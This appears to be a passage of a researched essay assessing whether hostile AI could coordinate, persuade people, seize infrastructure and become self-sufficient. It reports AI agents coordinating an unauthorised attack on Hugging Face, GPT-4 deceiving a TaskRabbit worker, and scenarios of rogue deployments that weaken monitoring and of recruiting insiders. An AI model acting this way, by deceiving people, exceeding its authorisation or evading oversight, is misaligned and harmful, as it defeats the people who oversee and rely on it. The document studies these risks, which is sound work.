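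It is also hard to tell how much the coordination achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that no single agent could have reached. But it did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the week they studied, and much of its work targeted a check that didn't exist. The agents were nearly all copies of one model and were reading the same paper, which probably explains why they made the same mistake. In a conflict, shared beliefs would help copies act together quickly, but a clever opponent might also deceive them all with one trick.

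### Are AI systems better at this than people?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the agents' communication and selflessness the most frightening parts of the incident. He writes in *Import AI 471* that humans have historically been very bad at co-operating in this way, and he worries that AI systems are "both better at coordinating than humans" and much faster.

The incident is good evidence for the second half of this claim. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier group of agents that were exchanging messages during a test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused a failure, OpenAI took the affected system offline. The incident managers did not realise how important the messages were, and testing resumed two days later. The agents had a new message board running within about a day.

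People were just as slow to share information between companies. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, nine days after most of them had joined it.

There is less evidence for the first half of Clark's claim. Human institutions have kept millions of strangers working together for decades, including people who dislike each other and have opposing interests. Armies have stayed together while an enemy was killing their members and trying to bribe the rest. The agents co-operated for less than a week, had similar aims and had little more than a test score at stake. They may be better than people at forming a group quickly, but they have not shown that they could hold one together when its members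 could gain something important by betraying it.

An article that Venkatesh Rao produced with AI assistance for his newsletter, Contraptions, disputes readings of the incident similar to Clark's, though it does not answer Clark directly. It suggests that the agents may have co-operated because they had learned habits of teamwork, were imitating human roles, or were returning favours. It also cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that people can't judge the agents' hacking ability without considering how poorly OpenAI had secured their environment.

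These explanations don't remove the danger, because agents that merely imitate teamwork can still break into a company. But they make it harder to predict what would happen in a larger conflict. A habit of helping other agents might disappear when their interests clashed. It might also help humanity, if agents on the human side could join a hostile group whose members trusted them too easily. Contraptions describes one agent that recognised the attack as unauthorised but went ahead once another agent posted GO.

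### How humans have acted together under threat

Humans have sometimes co-operated well against a common danger. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which eradicated the disease by 1980. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked or ordered about half the world's population to stay at home, and most people complied. Rival drug companies later helped make each other's vaccines.

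But governments also competed with one another. Several restricted exports of masks and other equipment in early 2020, and rich countries bought most of the first vaccines. COVAX, an international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt an agreement on handling future pandemics until May 2025. Countries therefore responded much faster when each could act alone than when they had to share something scarce.

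Nuclear weapons are a better comparison in one respect, because each state that gives them up has to worry about those that don't. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Almost every state has joined the 1968 treaty against their spread. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

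This restraint took decades to build, however, and an early attempt failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. Later agreements worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles from space. Governments could similarly watch large data centres, but would find it much harder to check what the AI systems inside were doing.

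People might unite more readily in an open war with AI than in a hidden one. Britain and the United States joined forces with the Soviet Union in 1941 despite deep mutual distrust, because Germany was an obvious and immediate threat to all of them. In a hidden conflict, governments might not agree that there was an enemy. Each government would also have reason to suspect that its rivals were exaggerating the danger to persuade it to give up its own AI.

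### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* lists Amodei of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines among the signers. Clark also signed the letter.

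It is unusual for so many leaders of competing companies to ask for limits on their own industry, which suggests that they agree about the danger. But signing a letter is easy. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so each can sincerely want a joint slowdown while working as fast as before. That is why they asked the government to coordinate one. Some investors objected that the leading companies were trying to use regulation to protect their position, or that a slowdown would threaten open-source AI.

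Competition law is another obstacle. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that companies did not need to wait for one to work on safety.

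Societies have good reason to stop companies from colluding, since agreements to produce less usually harm customers. Competition law keeps companies competing and restricts what they may agree in private, which is roughly what Drexler wants developers to do with AI systems. In a conflict with AI, this could leave humans more divided than the AI systems. Governments can change the law or order companies to act together, as they often have in wartime, but they would first have to recognise the conflict.

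Humanity could deprive a hostile AI of most of its computers without everyone's agreement, because a few companies run the leading models and a few governments have authority over those companies. OpenAI needed nobody else's consent when it shut down the experimental model on 25 July. Several companies would find it much harder to shut down systems that earned most of their income, especially if each suspected the others would keep theirs running.

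## Could AI persuade enough people to help it?

Divisions among humans would give a hostile AI a chance to win some of them over. Until it had its own robots, it would need people to do physical work, hold property, let it into buildings and networks, or stand aside.

Persuasion covers several tasks, which differ in how many people the AI side would need and how much it would ask of them.

| What the AI side wants | Example | People needed |
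|---|---|---|
| A change of opinion | Voters turn against a law that would let the government shut AI systems down | Millions, each doing very little |
| A single act | An engineer approves a network connection | One or a few, in the right jobs |
| A paid or coerced helper | Someone rents a warehouse in their own name and keeps quiet about it | Perhaps dozens |
| A mass following | Supporters defend the AI side for years, at a cost to themselves | Large numbers who stay loyal |

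Nearly all the experiments measure changes in opinion, and a few measure small acts, so evidence about helpers and followers has to come from court cases and history.

### How far AI can shift opinions

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's opinions by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

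| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
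| AI limited to human speed and message length | None | About 10 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

The AI's lead came mostly from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests the advantage comes from speed more than from a deeper understanding of people. It might shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at once.

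Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An AI side that needed voters to oppose a shutdown on a particular day could reach them just beforehand. To keep public support for years, it would probably have to talk to the same people repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether that works.

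People are also harder to persuade once they have made up their minds. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. The initial effect was still larger than that of a typical political advertisement. In a similar experiment on whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points. But a choice between humanity and a hostile AI would probably be more like the presidential election, at least once people knew they were making it.

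### The cost in accuracy

An AI that argues with many facts gets a larger share of them wrong. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.

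False claims seem to be a by-product of this method rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

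Participants in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed a persuader's errors, and how much it got wrong had almost no connection with whether they thought it had lied. In a real conflict, however, journalists, officials and other AI systems could check the claims and publicise the errors. That would matter more to an AI seeking a lasting following than to one that needed a single favour.

### Does knowing the person help?

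Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of moving people towards its side. Without it, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

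But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal details than without them. The much larger 2025 experiments found that personalisation added less than one point. However, a chatbot could learn far more than a few demographic facts from someone who had confided in it for a year.

### Do more capable models persuade much better?

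So far, persuasion has improved slowly as models have grown. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling a 13-point effect would take about eight tenfold increases, or over 100 million times as much computing. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained heavily for public use.

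Training methods made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a small open model produced 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the most persuasive. This raised the small model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. An escaped AI might therefore not need a large data centre to persuade people well.

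Comparisons between companies' models also suggest that more capable models are not always more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, the models raised the share of people who supported a policy by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 was the least. Instructions to use information made Claude more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, which casts some doubt on the idea that more facts always persuade better.

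Older evidence was less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The 2026 trials are better evidence about current systems because they used newer models and much stronger human opponents. They weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view that persuasion has a low ceiling, but do not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests.

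*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to testing that. Researchers paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader argued for one of two answers. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% of the time if it was a human who earned money for succeeding. But the human persuaders weren't trained experts, and the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their own interests. Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while the humans' did not.

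### From opinions to actions

Changing what people think may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the models to give information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective method for getting signatures.

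The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mainly among people who did. If the same is true in a conflict, AI would be better at getting existing sympathisers to act than at persuading opponents to help.

AI can also raise money. In the last of the 2026 experiments against experts, an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

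These acts took people a few seconds or pennies. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a longer experiment, is more relevant to recruitment because it tested whether an AI could build a relationship. It studied the methods of romance scams, in which criminals gain a victim's trust before asking for money. After seven days of conversation, participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and 46% did a task the AI asked of them, compared with 18% for the human. Criminals now use trafficked workers to hold dozens of these conversations at once, and an AI could hold far more without the workers.

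### Recruiting people against their own side

No experiment has tested whether AI can recruit people to help it defeat humanity. Persuading someone to sign a petition for a cause they like is very different from persuading them to commit a crime that could send them to prison or get their family killed. But an AI wouldn't have to reveal its real purpose, and most of its helpers could think they were working for a company, a foreign government or a criminal gang.

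People already accept criminal work from strangers online. In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had been in contact with the Russian mercenary group Wagner over Telegram, and an AI could have sent the same messages. But such recruits can be caught quickly. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and a court later jailed him for 17 years.

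Well-placed insiders can do much more damage. Aldrich Ames, a US Central Intelligence Agency officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 because he needed money. He betrayed at least ten agents and received about $2.5 million before his arrest in 1994. If one accomplice were enough, as Bostrom thinks, an AI with stolen money might only need to pay one insider like Ames.

Finding someone willing to help would be risky. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would help and one in 100 would report the approach. A system that contacted a million strangers would gain 100 helpers and 10,000 informants. It would do much better to choose people it already knew to be lonely, resentful or in debt. Chatbots may be well placed to do this, because people tell them about such problems and, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. However,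 an escaped system would lose access to those users, and one still running on its developer's computers would have to recruit people in conversations the developer might be able to read.

There are already a few cases of people acting for a chatbot or under its influence:

- In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. It claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. Human testers operated the website for it.
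- In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. He made its case in public and invited a lawyer to talk to it. Google dismissed him.
- On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged over 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot that he considered his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him. He was psychotic at the time.
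- In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users who felt attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

None of these systems seems to have followed a long-term plan, so the cases may understate what a deliberate recruiter could do. But such cases are very rare among chatbot users. The GPT-4o protest comes closest to a mass following, and it briefly stopped the model's owner from switching it off, which is what a hostile AI would want most. Complaining to a company is easy, though, and the protesters did not believe they were choosing an AI over humanity.

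A few people might knowingly help an AI against humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attracted trained scientists, who helped it make the nerve gas sarin and release it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should not resist being succeeded by AI. He was not proposing to help a hostile system, but such a system could find people who share his view and might be willing to help it.

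### How few helpers have been enough?

Very small groups have taken over countries. In April 1980, 17 soldiers led by Samuel Doe killed Liberia's president and seized power over nearly two million people. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the government of the Comoros with about 50 men. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that plotters win by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. Most soldiers then join them or stay out of the way, because they don't want to fight their comrades for a losing side. An AI could try to create that impression with forged orders and broadcasts, which soldiers would need to believe for only a few hours.

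Powerful allies do not guarantee success. The plotters who tried to take control of the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. The coup collapsed within three days, after crowds gathered around the Russian parliament and troops did not attack it.

Holding a country takes many more people than seizing it. In the 1930s about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service administered over 300 million people, but hundreds of thousands of Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks worked under them. The Spanish also depended on local allies in Mexico. In occupied Norway, Vidkun Quisling's pro-German party never attracted more than about 2% of the population. When he ordered teachers to join a new Nazi organisation in 1942, most refused. The government arrested about 1,100 of them but eventually gave up.

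Most people who keep an occupied country running do so because they need their wages, fear punishment or see no alternative, rather than because they support the occupier. An AI side might get the same grudging co-operation without persuading anyone if it controlled food, money or electricity. Until then, it would depend on secrecy or on human leaders whom people were already used to obeying.

### Can humans persuade people to resist?

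Humans could use the same models to expose an AI's lies and argue for resistance. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, the result might depend on who could reach people more often. Governments and companies would start with an advantage, since they run the networks and can require users to prove who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were all strangers to their audience, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. A friend could undo much of the effect of a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot.

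These advantages would help humans more in winning public opinion than in preventing betrayal. If the AI side needed only one of a thousand engineers to let it in, humans would have to keep all thousand loyal or make sure no engineer could do it alone.

Much of the public already distrusts AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This distrust would make it hard for an AI to lead a mass movement openly, at least in the United States. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI.

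However, people who generally distrust AI may still be persuaded when they talk to it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in experiments either.

More specific warnings may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how a language model works by playing the part of one in training. This made the odds of an AI then persuading them 42% lower, so an AI that would otherwise have persuaded half of them would have persuaded about 37%.

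Warnings about AI help less when people don't know they are dealing with an AI. A hostile system could hide behind a company with human managers, or pay a trusted public figure to speak for it. It could also encourage distrust of all AI, so that people refused help from systems that were still on their side.

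## Can AI gain control of physical infrastructure and run it without people?

With enough human helpers, willing or deceived, a hostile AI could gain access to power stations, factories and weapons. Wrecking them would be much easier than running them. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The hackers had no way to keep engineers out of the substations, so the engineers drove there, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours.

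An AI's data centres need the same electricity and engineers that people rely on. If the AI destroyed the society that supplies them, it would soon lose too, unless it could keep its computers, power and supply chains going without human labour. It might be able to do enormous harm long before it became self-sufficient in this way.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who did the work with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to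 disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Even if an AI could launch every nuclear warhead in the world, the team thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found a pandemic more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought an AI could probably kill a larger share than that, but it would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off once they understood the danger.

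Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get a few hundred million tonnes of them produced without international monitors stopping it.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed so that it could find and kill the survivors. The team concluded that an AI that lacked any of these would fail, but thought somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

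Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI which already controlled the world would have no need to hurry. Past genocides show that killing a population takes little technology once the killers control the territory. This is a good objection to using RAND's study to measure the danger after a takeover, but it doesn't show that the takeover itself would be any easier. The study is most informative about an AI that tries to kill everyone while people can still resist, and it gives good reasons to expect survivors in that case.

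A nuclear war would destroy many of the power lines and factories an AI depended on. A pandemic would leave the machines intact but kill the people who deliver fuel and make repairs. An AI that needed human workers would have strong reasons to avoid both. It could still threaten to cause one, and the threat might be credible if the AI expected people to switch it off anyway.

### Working through human hands

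Until it has capable robots, an AI needs people to do its laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

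Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing genetic material. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with a doubling.

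The trial is good evidence that reading a model's instructions was no substitute for practical skill in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI could do in a conflict. The models answered questions only when participants thought to ask them, on average 23 times a day. A hostile AI could watch its helpers through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened. It could also hire people who already had the skill. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, although beginners still lack the manual skill.

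### Breaking in by computer

Software controls much of the world's machinery, so an AI that was good at hacking might be able to reach that machinery without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence about this ability and distinguished between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, because an attacker has to do both.

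Mythos was clearly better at exploiting software flaws than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

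*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found the most significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. One simulation, called Cooling Tower, imitates the computers that control an industrial plant. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, the simulated networks had no defenders trying to throw the attacker out.

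AI hacking ability has grown faster than the institute expected. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate. It is unclear whether the latest jump is a new trend or a single leap. Early users' accounts in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that results still depended heavily on people to direct the models and check their work.

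### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei (2026) made a much stronger prediction in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which is a large network of hijacked devices under remote control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check the prediction.

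Botnets are already common. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the prediction, describes four that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026. The four had infected over three million devices in total, mostly cameras, video recorders and wireless routers. An earlier botnet, Mirai, spread by trying 64 common combinations of username and password.

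*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) includes replies from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea far-fetched and says its supporters don't explain how the agents would get from one step to the next.

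Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute makes the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run, because its devices do simple tasks using their owners' electricity. Agents need a model and the computers to run it. A company that provides the model can notice the attack and cut it off, and attackers using a freely available model must find their own computing power. Three million hijacked cameras could flood a website with traffic, but they couldn't run a leading AI model, so the agents controlling them would still run in data centres.

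This limit is weaker if the agents are already running on their developer's computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were, because they would not have to pay for anything. The developer could still shut them down if it knew what they were doing.

Other specialists thought the danger was real even if Amodei's wording was too strong. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to break into only a few companies with widely used software to cause damage around the world. An accident in July 2024 supports his claim. The security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. Many computers stayed down until someone repaired them in person.

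Even the damage Amodei feared would be less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. It would be a disaster, and AI could use it to threaten people, but the ability to disrupt payments and flights would not by itself let AI govern anyone. People would still own the buildings, cables and off switches.

### How close was the July incident to a takeover?

Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks people could lose these advantages without a battle. She wrote in August 2026 that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months agents would be able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible.

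The rest of her scenario depends on people continuing to do their jobs. The hidden agents weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. The company gives these models more and more of its work, including developing their successors, until the agents effectively run it. By then governments and armies may depend completely on the company's systems, and the agents can use that dependence to seize power by force.

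In reply, one reader listed ways AI might finally take over, including advanced nanotechnology, a sudden robot revolt and biological or nuclear weapons, but thought most of them would not be available within six months. Another reader pointed out that Cotra's six months applied only to the hidden deployment, and her later explanation supports this.

The reply still identifies a weakness in the figure, because Cotra was comparing how many agents took part, how well they worked together, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived, which mostly reflect what AI systems are inclined to do. The agents in July controlled no power stations, factories or weapons, and gaining control of them might be much harder than all the earlier steps. "More than 50%" is best read as a warning about how quickly the agents' behaviour had changed. METR, Cotra's employer, judged in 2026 that AI agents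 probably could not yet make a rogue deployment robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

Her scenario does make one physical step easier to imagine. The agents never have to capture the company's data centres, because the company keeps building, powering and repairing them. That works as long as people don't know that they are working for the agents. Once they find out, the AI side would need workers who would stay at their posts, or machines to replace them.

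### What AI would need to run without people

Mohseni's model expresses self-sufficiency as a single number, the AI side's independence, but the AI side would need some human services much sooner than others. It would need electricity first, because a data centre that loses its power supply stops at once, or after a day or two if it has diesel generators and nobody refills them. Gas and coal plants need regular fuel deliveries. Solar panels don't, but storms and worn-out parts would gradually disable them too.

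Repairs would become urgent more slowly. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. About 78% of the interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Software restarted the training almost every time without much human help, but could not replace broken parts.

An AI side could go without new chips for years. If every fault that Meta recorded in a processor or its memory had been permanent, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, half of them would still work after seven years. The AI side would have time to build its own chip industry if it could keep the power on and do basic maintenance.

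An AI would find it extremely hard to build its own supply chain for advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, and ASML depends on thousands of suppliers. Those suppliers need specialised glass, metals and chemicals, which depend on other companies to mine and refine the raw materials. An AI might design a simpler process, or accept older and slower chips that are easier to make. An AI that only wanted to survive could also manage with far fewer computers than one that wanted to keep hundreds of millions of copies of itself running.

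Without people, robots would have to do all of this physical work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because people already control robots remotely. If this is right, human-level AI would not need a separate breakthrough in robot control, but it would still need a very large number of robots with good enough hands.

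### How fast could robots multiply?

Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are fixed arms, which can weld a car but can't climb a ladder to mend a cable. Humanoid robots, which might do more of the jobs people do, are much rarer. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of a precise gear used in robot joints limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is 30 times present output, which implies that about 17,000 are now made each year.

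Even at 500,000 a year, making 100 million humanoids would take 200 years. Epoch AI expects the production limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but finds that output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open. Across all types of robot, production has been doubling about every three years.

*The industrial explosion*, by the research group Forethought, examines how much faster growth could become with AI in charge. In the first stage, it argues, AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Workers would be twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual jobs, which together would multiply output by 12. In the next stage, robots build the factories that build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but the paper tentatively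 suggests that the number of self-replicating robots might double in about a year with existing physical technology.

The difference is very large over several doublings. Growing from *N*₀ robots to *N* takes

doubling time × log₂(*N*/*N*₀).

| Doubling time | From 4.7 million to 100 million | From 4.7 million to one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 26 years | 46 years |
| 3 years | 13 years | 23 years |
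| 1 year | 4.4 years | 7.7 years |

The table favors the AI side by counting every industrial robot as a general worker. A stock of 17,000 humanoids, about a year's output, would have to double between 12 and 13 times to reach 100 million, which would take over 12 years even at one doubling a year.

Others have reached similar figures by different reasoning. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Cotra's opponent estimated that getting from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. The comparison is Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. An AI side that ignored regulators could save some of that time, but it would still have to build the factories.

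The estimate of one doubling a year is based on how long a dollar's worth of machinery takes to produce a dollar's worth of new value. Critics object that if labour became almost free, something else, such as ore or energy, would limit growth. The estimate includes the current cost of getting resources, but it can't show whether that cost would stay the same if demand were a hundred times larger. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a physicist uses tables of what each industry buys from the others and also estimates roughly one doubling a year. He doesn't think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier.

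Both estimates describe an economy at peace. In a war, the AI side would have to spend part of its output on weapons and defences, and its enemies would destroy some of the rest. Suppose that robots and factories produce a fraction *v* of their own value each year, the AI side reinvests a share *s* of this, and a fraction *d* of the machinery wears out. The doubling time in years is then about

0.69 / (*sv* − *d*).

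If *d* is 10% and the AI side's industry doubles in a year when it reinvests all its output, *v* must be about 0.79. Spending half the output on the war would lengthen the doubling time to 2.3 years. If bombing also raised yearly losses from 10% to 40%, the industry would shrink slightly, since *sv* would be just below *d*.

An AI that tried to build its industry during an open war would therefore be in a weak position. It would do much better to wait while people built the robots. Companies want robots that can mine, weld and repair other robots because they would be profitable. Each one installed would make the AI less dependent on people if the AI later gained control of those robots.

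### What people could switch off

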